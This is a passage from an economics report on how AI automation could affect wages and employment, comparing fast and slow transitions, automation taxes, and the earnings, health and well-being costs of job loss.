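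This argument applies to workers' total pay, not to each worker's, so some could lose most of their pay. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would need land and energy, and its residents would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that people own the land and would collect the higher rents. Tenants who own no land would have to pay those rents.

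The two models also conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy with no useful computing power. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages fall 85% from their peak to 1.0, the same as with no automation. People today owe part of their pay to the machines they work with, so a guarantee that they will earn at least what they would without machines still allows a very large drop.

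In Restrepo's model, the transition to this final economy can be gradual or abrupt, depending on whether chips or know-how are scarce. If AI can already do a job but there are too few chips, companies automate the least demanding tasks first and workers move gradually to the others, while total wages keep rising. If there are plenty of chips and only the know-how is missing, each breakthrough takes effect at once. When a group of workers' last remaining task becomes automatable, their pay drops suddenly to the cost of replacing them.

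### Physical work

Robot prices have fallen far more slowly than AI prices. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, estimate that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so its price halved only about every 13 years. At those rates, after five years AI would cost about a thousandth as much as it does now, and robots about three quarters as much.

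"Soft and Hard Singularity" splits the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work requires a body in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. During the pandemic, as many as 60% of workers could work remotely. If AI took all of those jobs, the physical sector would have to employ two and a half times as many people as before for everyone to have work.

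Kording and Marinescu expect cheap intelligence to raise the demand for physical work, because the two complement each other. Better recipes and lesson plans, for example, are useful only if there are cooks and teachers to use them. For the same reason, the gains from adding more intelligence eventually level off, which they call intelligence saturation. In their main simulation, wages rise while AI makes everyone more productive, then fall as office workers crowd into physical jobs. When the supply of AI doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout the automation of remote work and then level off. This fits Korinek and Suh's model, where a greater supply of machines benefits the people who do what machines can't.

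These results depend heavily on how easily virtual services can replace physical ones, for example when a video consultation replaces a visit to a doctor. Kording and Marinescu take their figure for this from research on labor and capital in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide. If the two kinds of service are close substitutes, wages fall more steeply in the late stages of automation.

Marinescu thinks AI is unlikely to automate most jobs in the medium run, because robots can't do in-person work cheaply enough. She still expects that many people will have to move from intellectual to physical jobs, often after long unemployment and at lower pay. The slow fall in robot prices is good evidence for her view of automation over the next few years but weaker evidence for later decades, since AI could improve the software that controls robots and help design them. Korinek and Suh consider it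 likely that AI will affect skilled manual jobs in much the same way as office jobs.

### Demand for human service

Some customers may want a human even when a machine would do the job better. Restrepo doubts that this will protect many jobs, and asks whether anyone would refuse to let an AI diagnose a sick child, when it was better at diagnosis, because it lacked "the human touch". This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for wedding singers and priests, because guests and congregations may care whether the singer or priest is human.

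Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. They also see two ways such jobs could disappear. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend leaving verdicts to people. And customers might one day be unable to tell robots from people.

A rich economy could employ everyone by spending a small share of its income on human service. Suppose each worker needs a job that pays $40,000 a year. If national income is $80,000 per worker, half of it has to go to human service. If AI raises income to $800,000 per worker, 5% is enough. The machines that replace workers also make the economy richer, so the premise that demand for human work will be too small is the least certain of the three.

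But the 5% has to come from whoever receives the income. If a small number of people own most of the AI, nearly everyone else could depend on how many cooks, tutors and musicians those owners want to hire. A wage of $40,000 would also buy less if the owners bid up the price of housing. Governments could add to demand by taxing AI profits and hiring people themselves. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

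### Employment in late 2026

None of the three premises is true of the economy of 2026. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, as Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. The four-week average of weekly new claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000 in early November, the lowest on record, according to Lichtenberg.

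Other figures were weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Unemployment can stay low without job growth because the workforce is aging and immigration has slowed, so fewer people are looking for work. Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year, while prices rose by nearly 4%. Employment in insurance had fallen for 13 months in a row, but Carbonaro doesn't attribute the decline to AI.

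According to Irwin and Brown, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The number has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate comes from researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, who think companies are hiring less rather than laying people off. They mention AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

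In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if it also reduces the share of people who work in the intelligence sector. The share of people in white-collar jobs is falling, though that category is not exactly the same. This alone doesn't mean wages will fall, because higher productivity could outweigh the effect of workers crowding into other jobs.

### Young workers

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at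 the start). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these companies grew by about 6%.

Several details point to AI. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is steady or growing where they use it to assist with their work. The gap remains when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at replacing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at replacing what people learn from experience.

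They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the difference in trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But a French study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, similarly found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Total employment at companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

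Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same harm in unemployment and didn't find it. They studied Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They concentrated on June, July and August 2026 because most new graduates look for work in summer, when their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate in summer 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one, whom official unemployment figures leave out. Including them made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

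Both American results can be correct. A graduate who can't get a job as a research analyst may become a restaurant manager. She is then missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data but counts as employed in the survey. The 10% growth in less exposed jobs suggests that many young people have made similar moves, the kind of reallocation the classic reply predicts. They may still be worse off, since the second job may pay less or offer no chance to advance. Others may have gone to graduate school, which would remove them from Fairlie and Wu's sample. A survey can also miss a small effect, so the absence of a significant increase doesn't prove that AI had no influence.

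### Amodei's forecast

In his May 2025 forecast about entry-level office jobs, Amodei also said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%. The American workforce has about 170 million people, so 17 to 34 million would be unemployed, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. The upper figure is larger than the total number of white-collar jobs in Irwin and Brown's report. Even if AI had caused all 1.5 million missing jobs, and everyone who might have held them were unemployed, this would account for less than one percentage point of unemployment.

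The forecast runs until 2030, but unemployment has so far moved away from it. The three forecasts Carbonaro cites put 2027 unemployment between 4.1% and 4.5%. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman has also said he expected more displacement by now.

Lichtenberg connects Amodei's later remark, about the 10% of a job that AI leaves to people, to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper, so people use more of it overall. If AI does 90% of the work on each claim, a claims handler can settle ten times as many. All the handlers keep their jobs only if there are ten times as many claims, but cheaper processing doesn't cause more car accidents. The argument fits software better, because many companies want programs they can't currently afford. It also fails once AI can do the last 10%. Amodei's forecast and his later remark can therefore both be true, because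 people could keep their jobs until AI does all of the work.

### What employment figures can reveal about future AI

The figures from 2026 are strong evidence that the AI that employers were using by then had not put large numbers of people out of work, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly everything. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are close to their peak when machines can do 80% of tasks, and a government that watched only pay and employment would see a boom. Nobody knows how far along that path the real economy is. The main simulations start with 61% of tasks automated, but Korinek and Suh chose that number to match workers' share of income rather than measuring how many tasks were automated.

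The lack of mass unemployment is consistent both with a coming collapse in employment and with an economy in which people will always have plenty of work. Pay in the jobs that displaced workers move into would help tell the two apart. If demand for human work is growing fast enough, pay for carers, cooks and electricians should hold up as former office workers join them. If their pay falls while employment in those occupations grows, the number of workers is growing faster than demand for them.

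## Why the same job losses do more harm when they come quickly

Losing three million jobs to AI in five years would probably do a country more harm than losing the same number over fifteen. People who lose their jobs at the same time compete for the same training courses and openings, and governments have less time to help them. Several economists have tried to measure this effect with models in which the economy ends up the same however long the transition takes.

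### The retraining queue

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models a country where AI eventually takes over 35% of all work, which is an assumption rather than a forecast. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve,

rate of adoption = κ × a × (1 − a),

where a is the share of the eventual automation that employers have already adopted, and κ sets the speed. Adoption speeds up as more employers use AI, is fastest at the halfway point, and slows down when few are left to convert. Going from 10% to 90% takes 14.6 years if κ is 0.3 and 4.4 years if κ is 1.

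Each step in adoption displaces workers. As a share of the workforce, the number who lose their jobs each year is

0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a).

Job losses peak at the halfway point, at 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast one, though the total is the same on both. In a country with 10 million workers where employers have already adopted a tenth of the eventual automation, another 3.15 million people lose their jobs on either path. In the worst year, about 260,000 people lose their jobs on the slow path and 875,000 on the fast one.

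Displaced workers then join a queue for retraining and new jobs. How quickly it moves depends on adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers an economy can retrain and place in a year. Instructors, course places and job counselors are all limited, and a country can't double them overnight. With U people in the queue and a capacity of Z, the number who find new work in a year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z)).

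The figure of 1.26 comes from the records of American training programs and means that someone who faces no queue needs about nine and a half months. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, capacity is 2.6% of the workforce a year, or about 260,000 people in the example.

| People in the queue | People placed per year | Average time in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 years |
| 500,000 | 239,000 | 2.1 years |
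| 1,000,000 | 260,000 | 3.8 years |

On the slow path, job losses never exceed the number of people the system can place. On the fast path they exceed it for the first 4.6 years, during which 2.86 million people lose their jobs and the system can place at most 1.21 million. If nobody gave up, at least 1.65 million would still be waiting at the end of that period, and placing them would take more than six years.

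But many people do give up. In the model, workers in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labor force for good, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early, and they take it if it is worth more to them than waiting. A long queue makes waiting less attractive because the new job comes later. That job may also pay less, since people who retrain in a rush push down wages in the jobs they enter. On the slow path 8% of displaced workers leave permanently, and on the fast path 26% do. In the country with 10 million workers, the faster transition pushes an extra 567,000 people out of the labor force for good, although AI eliminates the same number of jobs.

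Only the increase is a result of the model, since Levy Yeyati chose the 8% to match a 2024 survey of displaced Americans. In that survey, the share who had left the labor force ranged from 4% among those under 35 to 18% among those aged 55 to 67. To estimate how strongly people respond to worse prospects, he used data on Americans who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks between 2007 and 2011. About 9% of them stopped looking for work each month, and ten extra weeks of benefits lowered that share by half a percentage point. Both the change in benefits and the response were small, and the model extrapolates from them to a much larger change in prospects.

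The result also depends on adjustment capacity, which nobody has measured. Levy Yeyati set it equal to the highest rate of job loss on the slow path, so job losses on that path never exceed it. If capacity is half as large, 24% of displaced workers leave on the slow path and 45% on the fast one. Halving capacity therefore does about as much damage as more than tripling the speed.

The February 2026 version of *Too Fast to Adjust* concludes that governments should invest in retraining and then let AI adoption accelerate, rather than slow it down to protect workers. That is sensible if retraining can grow enough. But a capacity of 2.6% would mean retraining about 4.5 million people a year in the United States, and the federal program whose records the model uses trained 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 program year. Most displaced workers find jobs without such a program, so the real gap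 is smaller. Even so, doubling a government's training budget might barely change the total. An aging workforce makes the problem worse because older workers are less likely to complete retraining and more likely to give up, as *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes in a related model.

Employers have little reason to consider how their layoffs lengthen the queue. An insurer that closes its claims department at the peak of the slow path doesn't pay for the longer wait this causes for bank clerks and accountants. In the main scenario, one more worker displaced at that peak loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings, and the others in the queue together lose another 1.29 years by waiting longer. If the worker were displaced five years later, the others would lose only 0.46 years.

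### What faster adoption has to earn

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Counting only market output, Levy Yeyati calculates that AI would have to eventually raise labor productivity by 12.0% for the fast path to be worth its extra costs. Of this, 8.1 points make up for the work lost when people leave the labor force and 3.8 points for the time people spend in the queue. If time away from work also has value, which he puts at 58% of the lost earnings, the required gain falls to 7.2%.

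He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of how much AI will raise productivity: 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the 9.4% gain would justify the fast path, and only if time away from work is counted as a benefit. The threshold falls to 3.8% if AI takes a quarter of all work and rises to 9.9% if it takes 45%.

A Singularity would presumably raise productivity by far more than 10%, so the fast path would easily pass this test. But like the Kaldor-Hicks standard, the test gives no extra weight to the people who lose. If AI doubled productivity, the fast path would pass even though 26% of displaced workers would have left the labor force permanently.

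### Layoffs in good times and bad

The queue model's results depend on its assumptions, but past layoffs also show that the same job loss can cost a worker much more in a weak economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. They compared these men's earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs, and added up the difference over 20 years, giving less weight to later years.

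| National unemployment in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of previous earnings |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

For a claims handler who earns $60,000, the loss would be about $64,000 in the best years and $169,000 in the worst. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than expected in the first year and were still earning 15% to 20% less after ten to twenty years. Men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25% less at first and about 10% less later.

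Losing a job in a recession added most to the losses of young men. Men aged 21 to 30 lost the equivalent of 1.7 years' earnings if the economy was growing and 4.0 years' if it was in recession. Men aged 51 to 60 lost 1.7 and 2.1 years' earnings, counted over ten years because they were close to retirement. In Levy Yeyati's survey data, older workers were the most likely to leave the labor force, so a fast transition could harm both groups in different ways.

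Companies may lay off their least productive workers first, which would make job loss look more expensive than it is. Davis and von Wachter cite researchers who checked for this by comparing everyone at companies with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other companies. After adjusting for the share of workers who had lost their jobs, the estimates were about the same.

It is harder to know how much of the extra loss comes from crowding, because in a recession many people are looking for work while companies are also hiring less as their customers spend less. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* attributes the extra loss to a third change, employers raising their hiring standards for skilled jobs. Employers might do the same during an AI boom if many former office workers were looking for jobs at once, but strong demand for workers elsewhere could offset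 this. The earnings figures are therefore a better guide to job losses in a recession, when many routine jobs were lost in the past, than to job losses in a boom.

Slow displacement can also do harm. Even when unemployment was below 5%, losing a steady job cost men more than a year's pay on average. People who lose their jobs in a gradual transition would still need compensation.

### Workers who can't borrow

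The speed of job losses could do harm even if there were enough training places for everyone. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) study displaced workers whose income falls at first and partly recovers as they find other jobs. These workers would like to borrow against their future pay, but lenders are reluctant to lend to people between jobs. A dollar this year is therefore worth much more to them than a dollar in five years.

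Companies compare present and future profits at the market interest rate, but a 2023 draft describes workers whose jobs are automated as "effectively more impatient than firms". Suppose that delaying a new system would give a claims handler an extra $10,000 this year and cost $11,000 in two years. At an interest rate of 4%, the later cost is worth $10,170 today, which is more than the claims handler would gain, so the company sees no reason to wait. The claims handler is running out of savings and would borrow at 20%, but nobody will lend to her. At that rate, the later cost is worth only $7,640 today, so she would accept the delay even if she had to pay the whole $11,000 herself.

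The company has no reason to consider this, so it automates too early. Slowing automation can therefore make the economy more efficient, so even a government that doesn't care about inequality may have a reason to do it. In the simplest version of the model, a tax on automation combined with help in the labor market makes displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

Beraja and Zorzi also fitted a more detailed version of their model to American wages since 1980. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of consuming 0.80% more throughout their lives, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. The gain for society as a whole is 0.20%. A 2022 draft put that gain at 4%, so the direction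 of the effect is more believable than its size.

The problem disappears if displaced workers get enough money early. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that payments of about $20,000 to the average displaced worker would help as much as the tax does. If AI displaced 35% of the 170 million workers in the United States, the payments would total about $1.2 trillion over the transition. Beraja and Zorzi consider such payments expensive compared with existing programs, but a government that could tax the profits of a very productive AI industry might find the payments easier to arrange than a slower transition.

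### A temporary tax on automation

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy with a different model, in which the economy is a set of islands, each with its own kind of job. When machines arrive on an island, wages there fall to the cost of having a machine do the work. The workers leave at a fixed rate as they find other jobs or learn new skills, and wages on the other islands rise. The harm in this model comes from being stuck in a job that pays less and less, even if nobody is unemployed.

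They estimate that rate from the later earnings of Americans who did routine work in 1985, such as clerks, salespeople and factory workers. By 2007 these workers' earnings had fallen 16% behind those of similar workers in other jobs. Such a large and lasting gap suggests that few had moved, and the model reproduces it if only 2.7% of workers leave a disrupted island each year. At that rate, 76% are still there after ten years and half after 26. The model also assumes that another 2% retire each year and are replaced by younger workers who start elsewhere, which brings the halfway point forward to about 15 years.

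Without any tax, automation lowers the lifetime welfare of workers on disrupted islands by 1% to 3% and raises everyone else's by 8%. The best tax on automation starts at about 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. The government then phases it out because fewer people remain in the jobs it protects. With the tax, the disrupted workers gain up to 1% on average, and everyone else's gain shrinks by one or two percentage points.

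That falls just short of a soft Singularity. Even with the best tax, disrupted workers' expected wages dip by up to 10%, compared with about 12% without it, so the policy could easily fail the five-year standard.

The tax also props up wages in disappearing jobs, which gives people less reason to leave them. If workers respond strongly, the tax should end sooner, and in some versions of the model the government should later subsidize automation to encourage the last workers to move. Payments to displaced workers alone would avoid this problem, but the government would have to distinguish people who lost out to machines from those who lost out for other reasons. Lehr and Restrepo cite an American program for workers displaced by foreign trade, in which payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings lost.

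### Why a tax differs from slower invention

Lehr and Restrepo tested whether slower technical progress would help workers, as slower automation might. When they halved the speed at which the technology improved, with no tax in place, overall welfare fell by 0.42% in the case of routine jobs and by 0.05% in a second case, where workers faced competition from Chinese imports instead of machines.

Taxing software and slowing its invention can raise a worker's pay by the same amount, but only the tax raises revenue. Suppose that software can do an hour of claims work for $20, so a claims handler can't charge more than that. A 10% tax raises the software's price to $22, and she can then charge $22 as well. She can also charge $22 if slower invention means that the software costs $22 to run. Under the tax, the government collects the extra $2 for every hour the software works and can give it to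 displaced workers. With the worse software, the insurer spends the extra $2 on electricity and computer chips.

The tax causes some waste, because people do work that the software could have done for $2 less. A small tax causes little waste, since the waste comes only from the work that moves back to people. Slower invention, by contrast, makes every hour of machine work more expensive. Lehr and Restrepo also show that once the best tax is in place, faster progress always helps, because a government can use the tax to copy a slower path and keep the revenue.

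Under the theory, slower progress could still bring gains when governments do nothing. Faster progress is safest when workers can move quickly, displaced workers can still afford nearly as much as others, and most of the improvement comes late. A sudden jump in AI would violate the last of these conditions and may violate all three. The result for routine jobs comes from a technology that spread over two decades, so it is weak evidence about one that spreads in four years. The model also leaves out people who give up waiting in a long queue and any danger from the AI itself.

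The size of the tax doesn't apply to AI either. Lehr and Restrepo assume that machines for routine work cut costs by about 30% over 21 years, so a 10% tax could offset several years of progress. If the price of AI halves about every six months, as Kording and Marinescu estimate, falling prices would cancel a 10% tax in less than a month. To delay by five years when AI becomes cheaper than a worker, the tax would have to multiply AI's price by about a thousand.

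A tax on the whole cost of a new system would slow automation more than a tax on computing alone, since computing is only part of that cost. But where AI is already far cheaper than people, only a limit on the amount of automation would slow it much. For example, a government could auction a fixed number of permits to replace workers with AI each year. The auctions would raise public revenue, as a tax would.

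### The cost of delay

Slowing adoption also postpones its benefits. The slower of Levy Yeyati's two curves gives up about six years of the full gain from AI. This delay costs about $34,000 per worker in total if AI eventually raises output per worker by 7.2% from $80,000, and about $4.3 million if AI raises it to $800,000.

These sums can be compared with the losses a slower pace might prevent. Suppose 31.5 of every 100 workers lose jobs that paid $60,000. If they suffer the largest losses in Davis and von Wachter's table on the fast path and the smallest on the slow path, the slow path saves them about $3.3 million in total. The delay costs all 100 workers together $3.4 million with the smaller gain from AI and about $430 million with the larger one.

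If AI is very productive, delaying it therefore means giving up more income, while compensating displaced workers takes a smaller share of the gains. In the second case, a country could adopt AI quickly, pay every displaced worker several times what they had lost, and still be far richer than on the slow path. The argument for going slowly then depends on whether those who gain would pay, whether the money would arrive in time, and whether it could make up for the other things people lose with a job.

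Some harms of delay don't show up in output. If AI finds cures for diseases, more people would die because of a six-year delay. Slowing progress in AI itself would probably slow medical research, but a tax on replacing claims handlers doesn't have to. This is another reason to slow adoption in particular jobs rather than invention in general.

### If no other jobs await

All three models assume that displaced workers can find other work. In Levy Yeyati's, another part of the economy can always employ more people at a lower wage. Beraja and Zorzi include an occupation that machines can't do, and Lehr and Restrepo include islands that machines never reach. Experts disagree about whether this assumption will hold for AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), how strongly and how quickly AI will create jobs is one of the two main points that divide them on its effect on work.

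Historical evidence partly supports the assumption, but less so for older workers. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) found that people moved into the new manufacturing jobs of earlier periods fairly quickly because the skills resembled those they already had. The move to computer-based jobs took longer. Older workers struggled to make it, and younger generations gradually filled the positions.

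Even when jobs disappear slowly, displaced workers may not find new ones. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* notes that farm workers displaced by tractors could find work in factories. But when manufacturing shrank over the past 25 years, about two million men dropped out of the workforce because no nearby industry was ready to take them.

*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, presents a more optimistic model. Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5% even when they combine several extreme improvements in AI over 20 years. Workers in the model can retrain, and they remain useful for production and for generating the data AI needs. This is good news if AI continues to need people in these ways, but it offers little evidence about AI that can do both kinds of work by itself, which would leave people without jobs to move to.

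In that case more training places wouldn't help, because trainees would have no jobs to move into. A temporary tax wouldn't work as planned either, because workers would never leave the jobs it protects. Lehr and Restrepo cite a model by Guerreiro and colleagues in which a tax on robots ends only when the affected generations retire.

A slow transition could let employers cut more jobs through retirement instead of layoffs. If workers' ages are spread evenly between 20 and 65, about one in 45 retires each year. Over the 14.6 years of the slow path, 32% of the workforce retires while AI takes 28% of the jobs, so employers could in principle avoid nearly all layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Over the 4.4 years of the fast path, only 10% retire, so employers would have to make most of the remaining cuts through layoffs.

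But retirements don't always happen in the occupations where AI eliminates jobs. If claims handling disappears within 15 years, only about a third of claims handlers will have retired by then, and the rest would need to fill jobs left by people retiring from other occupations. Young people reaching working age each year would also find almost no openings. Relying on retirement would spare people who have built their lives around a job, but would leave many in the next generation without work.

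A slow transition would also give workers time to save. A claims handler who put aside a tenth of her $60,000 salary for five years would have $30,000, or half a year's pay. That could support her between jobs, but not for twenty years without work.

A worker who loses her job to AI would need an income from somewhere else, and a slow transition gives the government more time to arrange it. Suppose national income is $80,000 per worker and everyone who loses a job to AI receives $40,000 a year. When job losses are at their fastest, the yearly cost of these payments would grow by 1.3% of national income each year on the slow path and by 4.4% on the fast one. Once the job losses end, the yearly cost is the same on both paths, at about 16% of the original national income.

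## What losing a job does to a person

Public payments would replace only part of what people lose with a job. In countries where most adults work, people who lose a steady job tend to earn less for many years. They also become less satisfied with their lives and more likely to die early. A hard Singularity would cause these harms to many people at once. How much of the harm payments could repair depends on how much of it comes from lost pay rather than from having no job.

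### Lower pay for years

The best-known evidence on earnings comes from Pennsylvania, which had a severe recession in the early 1980s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used quarterly pay records for 5% of the state's employees from 1974 to 1986. It compared 9,568 people who left their employer after at least six years with 14,028 who stayed. Pay records don't show why people left, so the study looked separately at those whose firms had shrunk by more than 30% since the late 1970s, because most of them probably had no choice.

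The study estimated what these people would have earned without the layoff, using their earlier pay and how stayers' pay changed. Six years after leaving, they still earned 25% less than this estimate, with little sign of recovery after the third year. For a claims handler on $60,000, that would be a loss of $15,000 a year. The 25% figure leaves out anyone who went a whole calendar year without pay, so it mostly reflects lower-paid jobs rather than long unemployment.

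Their earnings also started to fall about three years before they left, while their firms were declining. Workers who kept their jobs at shrinking firms fell behind too, though by much less.

Former manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned about 20% less than expected, even if they stayed in the same narrow industry, while those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. If AI led insurers throughout the industry to close their claims departments, few claims handlers could find a similar job elsewhere, so the 38% loss seems the closer precedent.

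Earnings losses in Pennsylvania may have been unusually large. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* reports that Connecticut workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost more than 30% of their earnings at first, but at most 15% six years later. Losses depend on the state of the economy, as Davis and von Wachter found, but a strong economy doesn't remove them. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that if all of Pennsylvania had done as well as Philadelphia, the long-term loss would have been only 30% smaller.

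### Early death

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) links Pennsylvania pay records to national death records up to 2006. It compares men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 1986 with men who didn't. Each man had worked for a single employer from 1974 to 1979. The comparison adjusts for age, average pay in the 1970s and how much that pay varied.

In the first years after the layoff, the displaced men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. If the difference lasted for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. The effect was small for men who lost their jobs close to retirement age.

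These percentages apply to a small risk. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 other men. If AI displaced a million workers and losing their jobs had the same effect on them, about 1,500 more of them would die each year.

The layoffs that Sullivan and von Wachter studied probably caused deaths. Employers might choose to lay off workers in poor health, which would make layoffs look deadlier than they are, but the two researchers got consistent results when they also counted the workers who stayed at shrinking firms.

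Marinescu takes the deaths as evidence that being without a job is itself bad for people. Simple economic models instead treat work as a burden that people accept for the wage, which implies that losing a job on full pay would be a gain. But the deaths may be better evidence of the harm done by losing income. Layoffs lowered the men's long-term earnings by 15% to 20%. Given how strongly pay and death rates were related among these men, the lower earnings could account for 50% to 75% of the lasting increase in deaths, and less stable earnings for another 20% to 25%. These estimates rest on correlations, but they suggest that a secure replacement income could prevent much of the long-term harm. They are less informative about the first few years, when the men faced the shock, the search for work and the sharpest fall in pay all at once.

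Results from Europe are mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths among men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, and a Finnish one that found none. European workers usually keep their health insurance and often lose less pay. Picchio and Ubaldi (2023), in *Unemployment and Health*, pooled 327 results from 65 articles and found that unemployment harms health on average, but the effect is quite small. The Pennsylvania figures are therefore a better guide to the risk in countries with weak protection than to the risk in every country.

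### Lower life satisfaction

Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but the two groups may have differed all along. Panel studies avoid this problem by surveying the same people every year. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed West German men aged 20 to 64, who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 between 1984 and 1989. When men went from a job to unemployment, their ratings fell by 1.19 points on average. When unemployed men found work, their ratings rose by 1.12 points. The ratings of men who were still unemployed a year later hardly changed.

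*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, used twenty years of data from the same survey and included women. Its estimates imply the following differences from the same person's satisfaction when employed, with household income and health held constant.

| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1–2 years | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 2–3 years | −0.8 | −0.4 |
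| 3–4 years | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 4–5 years | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| 5 years or more | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The figures for long-term unemployment come from few people, especially among women, but there is little sign that men got used to being unemployed. They did get used to other misfortunes. The death of a spouse lowered satisfaction more than unemployment did at first, but most of that effect was gone after two years, and people recovered fully from divorce.

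Satisfaction begins to fall before the job ends. Men who would become unemployed within a year were already about 0.3 points less satisfied than usual, and smaller drops appeared up to four years ahead. Women's satisfaction fell clearly only in the last year. Some of these people may have seen the loss coming, while others may have had problems that later led to it. If fear explains much of the drop, AI could make claims handlers less happy years before it replaces any of them. Fear of losing a job doesn't seem to have killed workers in Pennsylvania, though, since Sullivan and von Wachter found no sign of higher death rates among those who stayed at shrinking firms.

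### How much of the drop is due to money

Researchers separate the loss of income from the loss of the job with an equation of roughly this form:

satisfaction = the person's usual level + u × unemployed + b × ln(household income) + other factors,

where "unemployed" is 1 for people without a job who are registered as unemployed and 0 for people with one. The number u measures what unemployment does at a given income, and b measures what income does at a given employment status. The two can be told apart because some people lose a job while a partner's pay keeps the household going, and others see their income change while they keep their jobs.

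Winkelmann and Winkelmann applied this method to the odds that a man would rate his life above 7, and found u = −0.96 and b = 0.13. Halving an income lowers its logarithm by 0.69, so the lost income contributes about −0.09, less than a tenth of the total. *Unemployment*, an earlier version of the study, put the share due to lost income at 7% to 15%.

That estimate is probably too low, because people can use savings to get through one bad year and surveys measure household income imprecisely. Yearly changes in reported income therefore understate the effect of a lasting loss. Deaton's comparison of countries gives a much larger effect, 0.838 points per unit of log income. At that rate, halving an income would account for 0.58 points, about half of the 1.19-point drop. This estimate is probably too high, since rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides income. Lost income could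 therefore explain anywhere from less than a tenth of the drop to about half. Even at the higher figure, replacing the income would still leave a drop of half a point or more.

*Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, a 2005 review that pooled 104 studies, found that the size of unemployment benefits made no difference to how much unemployment harmed mental health. This supports the view that money is only part of the problem. But benefits usually replace only part of a wage for a limited time. A full income for life, which some people hope AI will pay for, might do more.

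### How far people recover

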